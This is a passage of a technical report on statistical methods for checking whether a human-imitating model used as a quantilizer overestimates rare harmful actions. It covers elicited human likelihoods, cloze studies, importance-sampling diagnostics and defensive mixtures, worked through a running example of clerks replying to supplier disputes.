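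The average is 0.5 × 11.8 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 10, the correct factor. The clerks only had to supply the numbers 59 and 40. If people also gave some kind of reply that the imitator never gives, the average would leave it out and the factor would be too low.

### Paying for honest odds

In the experiment, players saw the start of a web page and two candidate tokens, the one that came next on the page and one from GPT-2 small. They said how confident they were in each, and better answers earned more points.

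A shrewd player can use how the pair was made to adjust her answer. Suppose clerks play the same game with a polite query and a threat, one written by a clerk and the other by the imitator. Clerks are 59 times as likely to write the query as the threat, which alone would suggest an answer of 98%. But the imitator is also five times as likely to write the query as the threat, so the odds that the clerk wrote the query are (0.59 × 0.10) to (0.01 × 0.50), or 11.8 to 1. A player who knew these probabilities would answer 92%. If she instead thought the imitator was perfect, she would answer 50% every time, and her answers would contain no information about h.

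Shlegeris and colleagues removed this incentive by multiplying the reward by the model's probability of the genuine candidate. A player who gives z a probability of p earns m(z) log p if z is genuine, and m(y) log(1 − p) if y is. Her expected reward is then proportional to

m(z) m(y) × [h(z) log p + h(y) log(1 − p)]

The factor in front does not affect the best choice of p, which is h(z)/(h(z) + h(y)). This holds whatever she believes about the model, because the same beliefs enter both the odds and the reward. The result assumes that she plays optimally. Shlegeris and colleagues call this assumption questionable, and some players found the scoring hard to understand.

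The scheme suits common actions better than rare ones. In the experiment, one candidate was always something a person had written. The company wants to check replies that clerks hardly ever send, so nearly every threat in the game would be the imitator's. A logarithmic reward also gives players little reason to be careful about long odds. If the true odds are 999 to 1, a player who answers 99 to 1 loses an average of 0.007 points before the weights are applied. A player who answers 60% when 70% is right loses about three times as much, although those odds are wrong by a factor of only 1.6.

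### The experiment of 2022

The 54 participants were laboratory staff and members of a Facebook group. They made 1,640 comparisons covering 120 pairs of a prompt and its true next token. Participants earned $15 for a full set of 120 comparisons, which took about half an hour, or 15 seconds per comparison. They could choose among eleven answers: 1%, 99%, and every multiple of ten from 10% to 90%.

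By this measure, people predicted the text worse than GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. In a separate game, 60 people guessed the most likely next token and were right 29% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-3. That gap shrank considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that are whole words, so people's unfamiliarity with tokens may explain part of it.

Shlegeris and colleagues accept that people probably scored poorly in the comparisons partly because they find it hard to state calibrated probabilities. One of their checks supports this: when they rounded all the answers more coarsely, the language models' scores became much worse, but people's scores hardly changed. People's finer distinctions therefore seem to have contained little information, but the company would be relying on them.

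People's true score was probably even worse. The average in the formula is heavy-tailed, and a small sample usually misses the few very large terms, so the method underestimates the loss (the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the true token). Shlegeris and colleagues measured this error on two language models whose losses they knew. With about 40 candidates per prompt, the estimate was up to 0.5 bits too low. The largest error was for a small model whose true loss differed from GPT-2 small's by 1.3 bits. The error grows with fewer candidates, and the human data had only about 10 per prompt. They did not correct for it because the gap between people and models was much larger than 0.5 bits.

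The company would have to be more careful, because a loss that is too low means an h(y) that is too high, which makes the imitator look safer than it is. Half a bit is a factor of 1.4, but that is an average over many prompts, and the estimate for a single reply could be much further off.

The method also assumes that everyone is equally likely to take a given action. Suppose nine clerks in ten would send a threat in 0.1% of disputes and the tenth would send one in 10%, so the office's overall rate is 1.09%. If the clerks report their own odds accurately, most will say 999 to 1 against and the rest 9 to 1. Those odds average 900 to 1, which implies a rate of 0.11%, so a perfect imitator would seem to overestimate by a factor of about ten. The company can avoid this by converting each clerk's odds into a probability before averaging.

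### Later comparisons of people and models

*To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2026) argues that current language models predict the next word far better than readers can. Since about 2022, studies have found that more accurate models match human reading times less well. Oh and Linzen attribute this largely to the models' memory. For example, a model can complete "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" with "Tupelo", which many readers don't know. Similarly, a clerk judging a colleague's dispute with a supplier may call a stern letter unlikely because she doesn't know that the supplier has broken three promises.

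Oh and Linzen estimate that it would take many millions of participants to distinguish the probabilities of two improbable words by collecting people's completions. In *Clozing the Gap*, Nair and Oh (2026) found that GPT-2's probabilities generally predicted reading times better than counts of people's completions did. But the counts came from fewer than 100 answers per word, and GPT-2's advantage disappeared when Nair and Oh estimated its probabilities from equally few samples. People may therefore have finer expectations than the counts show, and Nair and Oh call for better ways to elicit them.

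Large collections of human completions show how far a model's probabilities can be from people's. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) tested openly available language models from the Pythia family, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, on 3,085 sentence openings that each had at least 100 human completions. The best model gave a probability of only about 25% to words that three in four people had supplied. The rank correlation between model and people was 0.48. *Large-scale cloze evaluation reveals that token prediction tasks are neither lexically nor semantically aligned* (2024) reported that most models gave people's completions probabilities several orders of magnitude too low.

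When a model underestimates the words people choose most often, it must overestimate some others, because probabilities add up to 1. These models learned from general text rather than from the volunteers who completed the sentences, so an imitator trained on the clerks' own letters should match the clerks more closely. How closely it matches them would still need to be checked.

### Odds of ten thousand to one

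A scale that stops at 99% can't record odds longer than 99 to 1. Suppose clerks send threats in only 0.01% of disputes, so the imitator's 10% is 1,000 times too high. The closest answer people can give is that polite queries and refund requests are each 99 times as likely as threats. With those answers, the formula puts the imitator's figure at only about 20 times too high.

The scale is also coarse near its end. A clerk who thinks the odds are 30 to 1 must choose between 90% (9 to 1) and 99% (99 to 1), and either answer is wrong by a factor of more than three. Answers whose odds roughly double at each step, such as 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 to 1, would avoid this, but people may still be unable to tell 1,000 to 1 from 10,000 to 1.

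Longer odds therefore need a chain of comparisons. A clerk might judge a polite query ten times as likely as a formal complaint, a complaint ten times as likely as a threat to withhold payment, and so on for four comparisons, giving combined odds of 10,000 to 1. If 100 clerks each did this, they would make 400 comparisons, which would take less than two hours of work in total at the speed of the 2022 experiment. Estimating the same odds to within 10% by counting responses would take about a million responses.

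The errors multiply too. If each of the four links is typically wrong by a factor of 2 and the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical error of the whole chain is about 2^√4 = 4. If every link is wrong in the same direction, the error is 2⁴ = 16. Asking more clerks reduces independent errors but not a bias they share.

Suppose people habitually soften their odds and say 5 to 1 when the truth is 10 to 1. The chain then gives 625 to 1 instead of 10,000 to 1, and an imitator that overestimates the action 16 times looks accurate. Having clerks compare replies two links apart, and checking their answer against the product of the two links, can miss this bias. If they say 25 to 1 when the truth is 100 to 1, the answers agree but are still wrong. A better test uses common replies whose true rates the company can count in its records. If the stated odds for those replies are consistently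 too mild, the company can fit a correction, although applying it to much rarer actions is an extrapolation.

### Forecasts and behaviour

Even perfectly calibrated odds would describe how clerks believe clerks act, which can differ from how they do act. A clerk who sends a harsh letter on a bad day may have sincerely said beforehand that she never would. The imitator would then seem to overestimate the probability of an action it has copied faithfully.

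In *Cloze but no cigar*, Smith and Levy (2011) found large differences between how people continue a sentence when asked and how they continue it in ordinary writing. They had 134 students continue 300 four-word sentence openings, then looked up how the same openings continue in a trillion words of web text. The two sets of log probabilities had a correlation of 0.52, or 0.59 when they used books instead of web text.

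| Opening and continuation | Web text | Students |
|---|---|---|
| The time needed to… complete | 41% | 6.7% |
| When she began to… cry | 2.5% | 19% |
| It usually takes the… cake | never seen | 8.3% |

The students favoured familiar words and words that the opening brought to mind. Their completions may differ from the web frequencies partly because students aren't the people who write web pages, and partly because the task is artificial. A test in which clerks answer disputes would have the second problem too. But when Smith and Levy timed 38 other students reading such sentences, the completions predicted reading speed better than the web frequencies did. They tentatively conclude that people's expectations about their own language are partly wrong. Judgments that rest on those expectations would be wrong in the same way.

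A threat in a dispute may, like "cry", be a dramatic continuation that comes easily to mind. Students supplied "cry" 7.6 times as often as it occurs in web text. If clerks overestimated threats by the same factor, they would estimate a true rate of 1% as 7.6%, and the imitator's 10% would look nearly right.

### Using judgments to choose what to test

These errors matter less if the company uses the clerks' judgments only to decide which cells to test first, because that requires the order of likelihood but not the sizes of the gaps. De Varda, Marelli and Amenta (2023), in *Cloze probability, predictability ratings, and computational estimates for 205 English sentences*, collected completions and ratings for 1,726 words. For each word, about 80 people wrote what they expected to come next, and about 60 others saw the actual word and rated from 1 to 5 how much they expected it. A word with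 a probability below 0.001 will rarely appear among about 80 completions, but people can still rate it. The ratings correlated with the completion rates, and they were the best predictor of reading speed when readers pressed a key to reveal each word. These results make the ratings credible as a rough ordering, but they don't prove that the ratings order the rarest words correctly, since there are no completion counts to compare them with.

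The company already knows the imitator's probability for each cell, so it should first check cells that the imitator uses often and clerks consider unlikely. Suppose clerks rank threats to strike a supplier off the approved list as the least likely kind of reply, but these make up 3% of the imitator's replies to disputes. The company selects the disputes in which the imitator makes this threat most often, say 12% of the time, and has clerks answer 300 of them. If no clerk makes the threat, then with 95% confidence the clerks' rate is below 1% and the imitator's is at least 12 times as high. This conclusion depends on the clerks' replies and not on their ranking, so a poor ranking would only have led the company to test a less revealing cell.

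Before relying on a ranking, the company should check whether clerks correctly order some common replies that it can count. It should also reserve part of its responses for cells that look safe. If clerks wrongly believe that their colleagues often threaten legal action, that cell will drop to the bottom of the list and nobody would test it without the reserve.

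## How importance weights blow up and how to notice

Importance weights make the company's estimates correct on average over many runs. But the company will probably do only one run, and the estimate from that run can be wrong by a factor of 20 even when its reported error is small.

### The variance of a weighted estimate

Let p be the target distribution, s the proposal and w(x) = p(x)/s(x) the weight. The estimate of an average μ of f(x) under p is the mean of w(x)f(x) over n draws from s, and its variance is

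(1/n) × [Σ p(x)² f(x)²/s(x) − μ²]

The danger comes from dividing by s(x). Halving the proposal's probability for a situation doubles that situation's contribution to the sum. If f is 1 everywhere, the estimate is just the average weight, which should be 1, and the bracket becomes

χ²(p‖s) = Σ p(x)²/s(x) − 1

This is the chi-square divergence of p from s, which is zero only when the two distributions are the same. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) shows that the variance of the average of n weights is this divergence divided by n.

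Let p_A be the target restricted to a rare event A and rescaled to sum to 1. The squared relative error of the estimated probability of A is then χ²(p_A‖s)/n. In the earlier example of scores above 4, this chi-square divergence was 4.50, so a relative error of 10% required 450 draws.

The divergence can be infinite even when the proposal looks reasonable. Suppose the target density is e^(−x) for positive x and the proposal density is θe^(−θx), which falls off θ times as fast. The sum becomes the integral of e^((θ−2)x)/θ, which is infinite when θ is 2 or more. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (Sanz-Alonso and Wang, 2020) gives a formula for two one-dimensional normal distributions, which shows that the divergence is infinite whenever the proposal's variance is half the target's or less.

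If a company has a finite list of situations, or replies of limited length, the divergence is infinite only if the proposal gives zero probability to something the target can produce. Even when the divergence is finite, the largest possible weight can be so big that the estimate behaves as if its variance were infinite, as Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024) point out in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*.

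### How many draws are enough

Variance can also overstate the error of a typical run, because it may come mostly from enormous weights that hardly any run will contain. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, therefore study the typical error. Let L be the KL divergence of the target from the proposal, which is the average of ln w(x) over draws from the target. They prove that about e^L draws are necessary and sufficient to make the typical error small, provided that ln w(x) is close to L for most draws from the target. If ln w(x) typically differs from L by σ, the logarithm of the required number of draws is within a few multiples of σ of L. For the relative error of a rare event's probability, p_A replaces p as the target.

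"Necessary" here refers to the hardest case, f = 1, and other averages may need fewer draws. The proof also shows that with too few draws, the average weight usually comes out too low, because the large weights that should bring it up to 1 are missing. The averages in the human-likelihood study by Shlegeris and colleagues came out too low for the same reason.

The number of draws needed grows exponentially with the length of what is sampled. Suppose each step of a reply has two options, which the proposal picks equally often, while the target picks one of them 66% of the time. The KL divergence per step is about 0.05 nats, and the chi-square divergence (χ²) is about 0.1. Over 200 independent steps, the KL divergences add up to 10 nats, which requires e^10, or about 22,000 draws. The quantity 1 + χ² multiplies from step to step and reaches 1.1^200, or about 190 million, and that many draws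 would still leave a relative error of 100%.

The number of draws needed in this example is closer to the larger figure. Under the target, ln w has a mean of 10 but a standard deviation of about 4.4, so the theorem's condition holds only loosely. With 22,000 draws, the average weight would typically be about a third of its correct value. Raising it to around 90% takes on the order of 100 million draws. In much longer sequences the spread matters less, because L grows in proportion to the number of steps and σ only with its square root. A variance-based estimate of the number of draws is then far too high, as Chatterjee and Diaconis say.

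A proposal for whole letters must therefore stay close, token by token, to the imitator's own aggressive letters. It can differ by any amount from the imitator's ordinary letters, because only its divergence from p_A matters.

### Ten ordinary orders among 990 disputes

Weights can also blow up when no sequences are involved. Suppose the company wants to estimate the clerks' overall rate of aggressive replies, h(A) = 0.00208, by giving them 1,000 situations. Because aggressive replies are more likely in disputes, it chooses 990 disputes and 10 ordinary orders. Each dispute then has a weight of 0.01/0.99, or about 0.01, and each ordinary order a weight of 0.99/0.01 = 99.

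About 10 of the replies to disputes will be aggressive, and together they will add 0.0001 to the estimate. Clerks reply aggressively to 0.2% of ordinary orders, so there is a 98% chance (0.998^10) that none of 10 ordinary orders gets an aggressive reply.

| Aggressive replies to ordinary orders | Chance | Estimate of h(A) | Reported standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 0.0001 | 0.00003 |
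| One | 2% | 0.099 | 0.099 |

The estimates average to the correct value, 0.00208, over many runs, but no single run comes close to it. The usual estimate is 21 times too low. Its reported standard error is about 0.00003, while the true standard error of the procedure is 0.014, more than 400 times as large. Reaching a relative error of 10% with this mix would take about 4.5 million responses, compared with 48,000 for plain sampling.

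The two outcomes mislead the company in opposite directions. In the usual run, the clerks look less aggressive than they are. Even a perfect imitator, with exactly the clerks' rates in every situation, would appear to overestimate their aggression 21-fold, and the company might reject a good model. In the rare run, a single bad-tempered reply to a routine order makes the clerks look 48 times as aggressive as they are, so an imitator that overestimated their aggression by a factor of 40 would pass. The reported error in the rare run is as large as the estimate, which is a warning sign, but a company hoping for a pass might still accept the result.

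### Warning signs, and when they fail

The standard error computed from the sample is the most obvious warning sign, but a poor one. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that for any tolerance there is a sample size, the same for every target and proposal, at which the estimated variance will very probably fall below that tolerance. Since some problems need far more draws than others, a test that passes them all at the same sample size can't be measuring convergence. The sample sizes in the proof are impractically large, about 10^303 for a tolerance of 0.1, so the proof shows only that the test is flawed in principle. The clerks' example shows the same failure with 1,000 responses.

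Other diagnostics use the weights themselves. The effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. It equals n when all the weights are the same and is close to 1 when one weight dominates. Sanz-Alonso and Wang show that it is approximately n/(1 + χ²). Chatterjee and Diaconis propose the largest weight's share of the total, averaged over repeated simulations, and suggest a threshold such as 1%. Both diagnostics reveal the problem in the sample of 990 disputes and 10 ordinary orders, where the effective sample size is about 10 out of 1,000 and each ordinary order has 10% of the total weight.

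Vehtari and colleagues fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for the extremes of a sample, to the largest weights. With S draws, they use the top 20% or the top 3√S, whichever is fewer. The shape parameter k describes how heavy the tail is. The variance is finite if k is below 0.5, and the mean does not exist if k is 1 or above. Their method also replaces the largest weights with evenly spaced quantiles of the fitted distribution, and in their experiments the resulting estimates were reliable up to about k = 0.7. Smaller samples need a stricter limit of 1 − 1/log₁₀(S), which is 0.67 for 1,000 draws and 0.5 for 100.

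The fitted k describes the weights drawn so far, and later weights may differ. In an earlier version of *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015) fitted k for three pairs of target and proposal. The values were 0.66, 0.66 and 0.64 with 100 draws, and 0.66, 0.47 and −0.28 with many more.

Elvira and Martino (2021), in the review *Advances in Importance Sampling*, warn that although a low effective sample size signals a problem, a high one does not prove the estimate is reliable. Suppose the company's proposal draws an ordinary order only once in 10,000 draws. There is a 90% chance that 1,000 draws contain only disputes. In that case all the weights are equal, so the effective sample size is the maximum of 1,000, the largest share is 0.1%, and the weights have no tail to fit a curve to. Chatterjee and Diaconis give a similar counterexample to their own diagnostic,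 in which half the target's probability is on a single point that the proposal almost never draws.

A simpler check would catch both cases. The average weight should be 1, and in the all-dispute sample it is 0.01, a sign that the sample leaves out 99% of everyday work. The company can compute this average because it knows p(x) and s(x) exactly. But the check is insensitive to small omissions. Leaving out a region with a millionth of the target's probability lowers the average only from 1 to 0.999999, and for a rare event that region may be all of A.

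### A region the proposal never visits

When the imitator's aggressive letters are rare, the company has to use a proposal aimed at A, and diagnostics become harder to interpret. Suppose the x from the earlier example, which follows a standard normal distribution, now measures a letter's tone, and suppliers give way to both extreme hostility (x above 4) and heavy flattery (x below −3). The imitator's probability of A is then 0.00138, with 0.0000317 from hostility and 0.00135 from flattery.

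The company has found only the hostile letters, and uses the proposal that the cross-entropy method reached for them, a normal distribution with mean 4.23. From 4,500 draws it estimates a probability of about 0.0000317, with a reported relative error of 3%. Among the draws that land in A, the effective sample size is about 820 and the largest weight is 0.24% of the total. No hostile letter can have a weight above 0.00034, so there is no heavy tail for k to detect. Repeated runs also agree. But the estimate is 44 times too low, because this proposal produces a sufficiently flattering letter only about once in four trillion draws.

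If the company computed the diagnostics over all the draws, including those outside A, they would look terrible, with an effective sample size of only a handful. But they would look just as bad if flattery didn't work on suppliers and the estimate were excellent, because a proposal aimed at A is supposed to neglect everything else. Diagnostics on all the draws therefore give a warning whether or not a region of A is missing, and diagnostics on the hits alone give no warning in either case.

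Even if the company knew the true variance, it couldn't tell from that whether a typical run is right. Suppose that flattery works only below −6, so its probability is about one in a billion. Ignoring it changes the answer by one part in 32,000, so almost every run is as accurate as its estimated error indicates. Yet the true variance per draw is about 2 million, some 70 billion times that of plain sampling, because a flattering letter would have an enormous weight on the rare occasions it was drawn.

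Proposals chosen for good theoretical reasons can have this problem. Large deviations theory identifies the most likely way for a rare event to happen, and people often recommend centring the proposal there. Glasserman and Wang (1997), in *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*, constructed cases where such a proposal provably performs badly. As the event becomes rarer, the variance can shrink more slowly than it does under plain sampling.

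Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove a general version of the tone example while studying how to test self-driving cars. Their event is x ≥ γ or x ≤ −kγ, where 0 < k < 3 (this k is unrelated to the Pareto k), and their proposal is centred on γ. As γ increases, the true relative error grows exponentially. Unless the number of draws also grows exponentially, the estimate settles on the probability of the right-hand region alone, and the error computed from the sample very probably looks acceptable. They warn that the cross-entropy method has the same weakness if its family of proposals is too simple to cover every region, as does splitting if the copies don't spread out enough.

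They give up on an exact estimate and compute an upper bound instead. They assume that the inputs are normally distributed and that increasing any coordinate of a point in A never takes it out of A. Any point that is no larger than a known safe point in every coordinate is therefore also safe. A neural network learns a region that includes all of A and possibly some safe points. An optimiser then finds the most probable point in each part of that region, and the proposal gets one component centred on each. If the network is poor, the bound is looser but still valid. The follow-up, *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021), argues that the cross-entropy method and splitting can underestimate without any warning even when the assumption about A holds.

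The company can't get such a certificate for letters, which have no obvious coordinates with this property. The tone example violates it, since increasing x from −4 to 0 turns a successful flattering letter into an ordinary one. The plain draws from the imitator suggested earlier would help more. Three thousand would contain about four flattering letters in A, enough to show that the proposal had missed something. A defensive mixture includes such draws in the proposal itself.

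### Capping the weights, or dividing by their sum

Statisticians often cap large weights, commonly at √n times the average weight. In the sample of 990 disputes and 10 orders, this lowers the weight of an ordinary order from 99 to about 32. If the company still divides by 1,000, the rare run with one aggressive reply to an ordinary order now gives an estimate of 0.032 instead of 0.099, and the true standard error falls from 0.014 to 0.0045.

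The cap biases the estimate towards zero. The average over many runs falls from 0.00208 to 0.00073, about a third of the correct value. The cap makes rare overestimates less extreme, but it does not change the 98% of runs whose samples contain no such reply, which still give 0.0001.

Whether the bias is acceptable depends on which probability the company is estimating. For h(A), an estimate that is too low is the safer mistake, but capping the weights of simulated replies lowers the estimate of m(A|x) and could hide the problem the company is looking for. The smoothing method of Vehtari and colleagues usually has less bias than a plain cap because it spreads the largest weights along the fitted curve instead of cutting them all to the same value. In their simulations, it always had a smaller error than unmodified weights, and the plain cap did better in only one case.

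Another common adjustment is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of draws. These self-normalised estimates require knowing the weights only up to a constant factor, and they remove one source of noise. If the company draws situations at random and happens to get 13 ordinary orders instead of 10, the weights add up to nearly 1,300. Dividing by the 1,000 draws would put the probability of something every clerk always does at 130%, while dividing by the sum gives 100%.

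Self-normalised estimates are slightly biased, but the bias disappears as the sample grows. Sanz-Alonso and Wang give a bound of 4(1 + χ²)/n on this bias for any quantity between −1 and 1. For the mix of 990 and 10, 1 + χ² is about 98, so the bound with 1,000 draws is 0.39, which is too loose to be useful for a rate of 0.002.

A missing region can cause much larger errors. In the sample of only disputes, dividing by the number of draws gives an overall rate of 0.0001, which is 21 times too low. Dividing by the sum of the weights gives 0.01, almost five times too high, because that formula treats disputes as if the clerks handled nothing else. Computing both estimates is useful because a large gap between them means that the average weight is far from 1.

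### A question with bounded answers

The company can avoid much of this trouble by asking about excess mass instead of the total human rate. Taking m outside the bracket in the sum of m − h gives

excess mass = Σ m(y|x) × (1 − h(y|x)/m(y|x)), over y in A with m > h

This is an average over replies drawn from the imitator. A reply counts as 1 − h/m if it is in A and the imitator overestimates it, and as zero otherwise, so every value lies between 0 and 1. A reply that people give far more often than the imitator does has a very large h/m, which would make an ordinary weighted estimate unreliable, but here it counts as zero.

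In a dispute, 10% of the imitator's replies are aggressive, and if the factor of ten applies to all of them, each counts as 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The average over all replies is then 0.09, the figure found earlier. Because the values are bounded, Hoeffding's inequality gives an error limit that doesn't depend on the shape of either distribution. With about 740 aggressive replies from the imitator, the average among them is within 0.05 of the correct value with 95% confidence. Multiplying by m(A|x) = 0.1 gives the excess mass to within 0.005.

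The excess mass in a missed region of A is at most the probability the imitator gives that region, as with situations that the company leaves out. Plain draws from the imitator seldom miss a region with much probability. But if the company samples from a proposal aimed at A, it again needs weights and risks never visiting a large region.

Summing the excess mass over all actions, instead of only those in A, gives the total variation distance between the imitator and people. This distance can't exceed 1 however far apart the distributions are, which makes it easy to estimate. Sanz-Alonso finds that the same bound makes it a poor guide to the number of weighted draws a problem needs.

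The remaining difficulty is finding h/m for each reply, or at least for each cell. Clerks' responses give only a noisy estimate of h, and the noise inflates the estimated excess mass, because underestimates of h can add to the excess while overestimates are cut off at zero. Suppose clerks and the imitator both make a certain kind of threat in 1% of disputes, so the true excess is zero. If clerks answer 50 disputes, there is a 61% chance that none of them makes the threat, and the imitator's entire 1% then counts as excess. If the threat appears at least once, the estimated human rate is at least 2% and nothing counts as excess. On average, 61% of the imitator's probability is wrongly counted as excess.

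With 300 responses the figure is still 22%. The company can work out this false excess in advance by simulating clerks who behave exactly like the imitator, and treat only a clearly larger result as evidence against the model. The bias nearly disappears where the imitator's rate is far from the clerks', as it is for aggressive replies as a whole. An estimate of the clerks' true 1% rate from 300 disputes will almost never exceed the imitator's 10%, so nothing is cut off, and overestimates and underestimates cancel on average.

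## What makes a proposal distribution trustworthy

Importance weights correct for the proposal only if the context pool matches real use, the proposal reaches every region that matters, and the company computes the weights from the proposal it actually used. The company can't confirm these assumptions from the clerks' replies.

Mistakes in the weights are the easiest to find. Suppose the company draws 1,000 situations, about 800 from a file of disputes and 200 from the whole pool. A dispute could have come from either source, so its proposal probability must count both. If the company instead weights each situation by the source that supplied it, disputes from the file get a weight of 0.01 and everything from the pool gets a weight of 1. The estimate of the overall rate h(A) then averages 0.8 × 0.0001 + 0.2 × 0.00208 = 0.0005, about a quarter of the true value. The mistake is detectable because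 the average weight is 0.208 instead of 1. Weighting by single sources is correct on average if each source covers everything, but Elvira and Martino report that even then, weights based on the whole mixture never give a higher variance.

The pool is harder to check because no proposal built on it can produce a situation it lacks. Let δ be the share of real use with no counterpart in the pool. If A is the top fraction q, A has probability q under the imitator in each of those situations, so their excess mass is at most δq. The cost bound divides this mass by q, so they can add at most δ × c_max to the quantilizer's expected cost. The company can estimate δ by looking for a counterpart to each of 300 recent situations. If all of them have one, δ is below 1% with 95% confidence, though someone has to decide what counts as a counterpart.

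A pool also goes out of date, partly because of the quantilizer itself. Suppliers who get firmer letters will send back replies that no clerk has ever answered. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* cites a result by Ross and Bagnell: if an imitator errs at a rate ε per action in situations that people created, its error rate in situations that its own actions created can be as high as T²ε. Here T is the number of actions in an episode, so the factor is 36 for an exchange of six letters.

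### Letting the imitator choose the questions

The company found out that disputes matter by looking for situations where m(A|x) is high. This is circular, because the test is supposed to check the imitator's estimates of where A is rare.

The circularity does not bias the estimate of a human rate, because the weight p(x)/s(x) does not contain m. The danger, as with ordinary orders, is that the proposal almost never samples situations where people act and the imitator doesn't.

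The labelling experiments described earlier showed the same danger when a model is used to choose which data people label. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) collects more labels where the model is less certain. To address the danger, *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) blends this approach with uniform sampling, and uses more uniform sampling when the uncertainty scores are poor. In a simulation in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026), the median best share of uniform sampling was 75% when the model's uncertainty guided the rest. The paper's own method, which chooses labels differently, did not consistently need blending.

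### Keeping a share of plain sampling

A defensive mixture is the importance-sampling version of this remedy. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, recommends drawing a fixed share a of the sample from the target distribution p and the rest from a proposal g aimed at the event:

s(x) = a p(x) + (1 − a) g(x)

Since g(x) can't be negative, s(x) is at least a p(x), and so the weight w(x) = p(x)/s(x) is at most 1/a. This also limits the second moment, the average of the squared contributions. Because s(x)w(x) = p(x),

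Σ s(x) w(x)² f(x)² = Σ p(x) w(x) f(x)² ≤ (1/a) Σ p(x) f(x)²

The sum on the right is the second moment under plain sampling. However bad g is, the mixture multiplies it by at most 1/a.

Hesterberg generally uses a share between 0.1 and 0.5. He tested the idea on a score with a standard normal distribution, estimating both its mean and the 1% chance that it exceeds 2.326. The aimed proposal was a normal distribution centred on 2.326. He ran 2,000 experiments of 40 draws for each mixture.

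| Share of plain draws | Squared error for the 1% probability (squared percentage points) | Squared error for the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.475 | 0.025 |
| None | 0.068 | 16.4 |
| 10% | 0.075 | 0.096 |
| 50% | 0.13 | 0.031 |

Taking 10% of the draws from the original distribution made the rare-event estimate about a tenth worse but reduced the error for the mean by a factor of 170. This matters to anyone using one sample to estimate several quantities.

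For the clerks, let a = 0.2 and let g contain only disputes. Of 1,000 situations, about 198 are ordinary orders with a weight of 5, and 802 are disputes with a weight of 0.0125. The estimate of h(A) has a standard error of 0.0031, compared with 0.014 for the earlier mix of 990 disputes and 10 ordinary orders. Plain sampling is still better for this question, with a standard error of 0.0014. For the share of situations that are disputes with an aggressive reply, the mixture keeps 80-fold of a possible 100-fold gain.

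Capping the weights doesn't make rare replies appear, though. In two runs out of three (0.998^198, or 67%), none of the 198 ordinary orders gets an aggressive reply, and the estimate is about 0.0001 again, with a reported standard error of about 0.00004.

An exact interval reflects the uncertainty better. Suppose 8 of the 802 replies to disputes are aggressive and none of the 198 replies to ordinary orders are. If we split the 5% chance of error into 4% for ordinary orders and 1% for disputes, the clerks' rate of aggressive replies could be as high as 1.6% on ordinary orders and 2.2% in disputes. That means h(A) could be as high as 0.016, nearly eight times its true value.

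To get the upper limit for ordinary orders below 0.001, the company would need about 3,000 of them with no aggressive replies. Plain sampling yields that many in 3,030 situations, so the mixture saves nothing here. The large savings in earlier examples came from leaving out ordinary orders, which was safe only because the company already knew that the imitator practically never replies aggressively to them. Any saving in human responses depends on similar prior knowledge about the unsampled region.

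### Regions that plain draws can't reach

A defensive mixture also helps when the company simulates the imitator. In the earlier letter-tone example, the proposal missed the flattering letters. If a fifth of the 4,500 draws are plain, they contain an average of 1.2 successful flattering letters and have a 70% chance of containing at least one. A single such letter adds 0.0011 to an estimate that would otherwise be 0.00003, so the jump would be obvious. But if flattery worked only once in a million letters, the 900 plain draws would have only a 0.1% chance of including a success.

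Owen's lecture slides *Monte Carlo* (2018) give an example with two independent standard normal scores, where the event is that the larger one exceeds 6. Ten rounds of the cross-entropy method, with 1,000 draws each, moved the proposal towards high values of one score and ignored the other, so the estimate was about half the true value. The event has a probability of two in a billion, so no practical share of plain draws would contain the missing half.

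The solution is to give each region its own component in the mixture. Owen mentions work on electrical grids with about 5,000 ways to fail, each of which can have a component that oversamples it. He notes that this covers only known failures.

More components mean fewer draws for each, and a defensive mixture can do much worse than its best component would have done alone. He and Owen (2014), in *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling*, describe a correction that Owen and Zhou published in 2000. Each component's probabilities add up to 1, so the average of q_j(x)/s(x) over draws from the mixture is known to be 1 for every component q_j. If a sample's average differs from 1, a regression can use the difference to adjust the estimate. With the best regression coefficients, the variance is at most

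min over j of σ_j²/(n α_j)

where α_j is the share of component j and σ_j² is the variance per draw when sampling from it alone. The estimate is then at least as good as if the company had kept only the draws from the best component, and the company doesn't need to know which one that is.

He and Owen also show that keeping every component in use raises the lowest achievable variance only slightly. With five components and 1,000 draws, requiring at least 10 draws from each raises it by at most about 4%.

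### Why overestimates are easier to find

The quantilizer's guarantee does not require full knowledge of what people do, because it fails only on actions where m exceeds h, and the imitator produces those actions itself.

For a given dispute, let E be the set of replies in A that the imitator overestimates. The excess mass, m(E) − h(E), can't be larger than m(E), so a plain draw from the imitator lands in E with probability at least equal to the excess. If the excess is 0.001 or more, 3,000 plain draws will include at least one overestimated reply with at least 95% probability. At q = 0.0001, the excess can't exceed 0.0001. If it is half that, drawing an overestimated reply with the same probability takes about 60,000 draws, which require only computer time.

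The imitator's draws provide no information about threats that clerks make and the imitator doesn't. Missing those threats produces underestimates, which leave the bound intact, so the circularity is harmful mainly when the company wants the human rate for its own sake.

A search can find a reply whose probability the imitator overestimates without showing that it is overestimated. In a dispute, about 300 of 3,000 replies drawn by plain sampling are aggressive, and only human data can show which of those replies clerks would rarely send. The comparison with human data works cell by cell, so the search must cover every cell, and the cells must be fine enough to reveal an overestimate.

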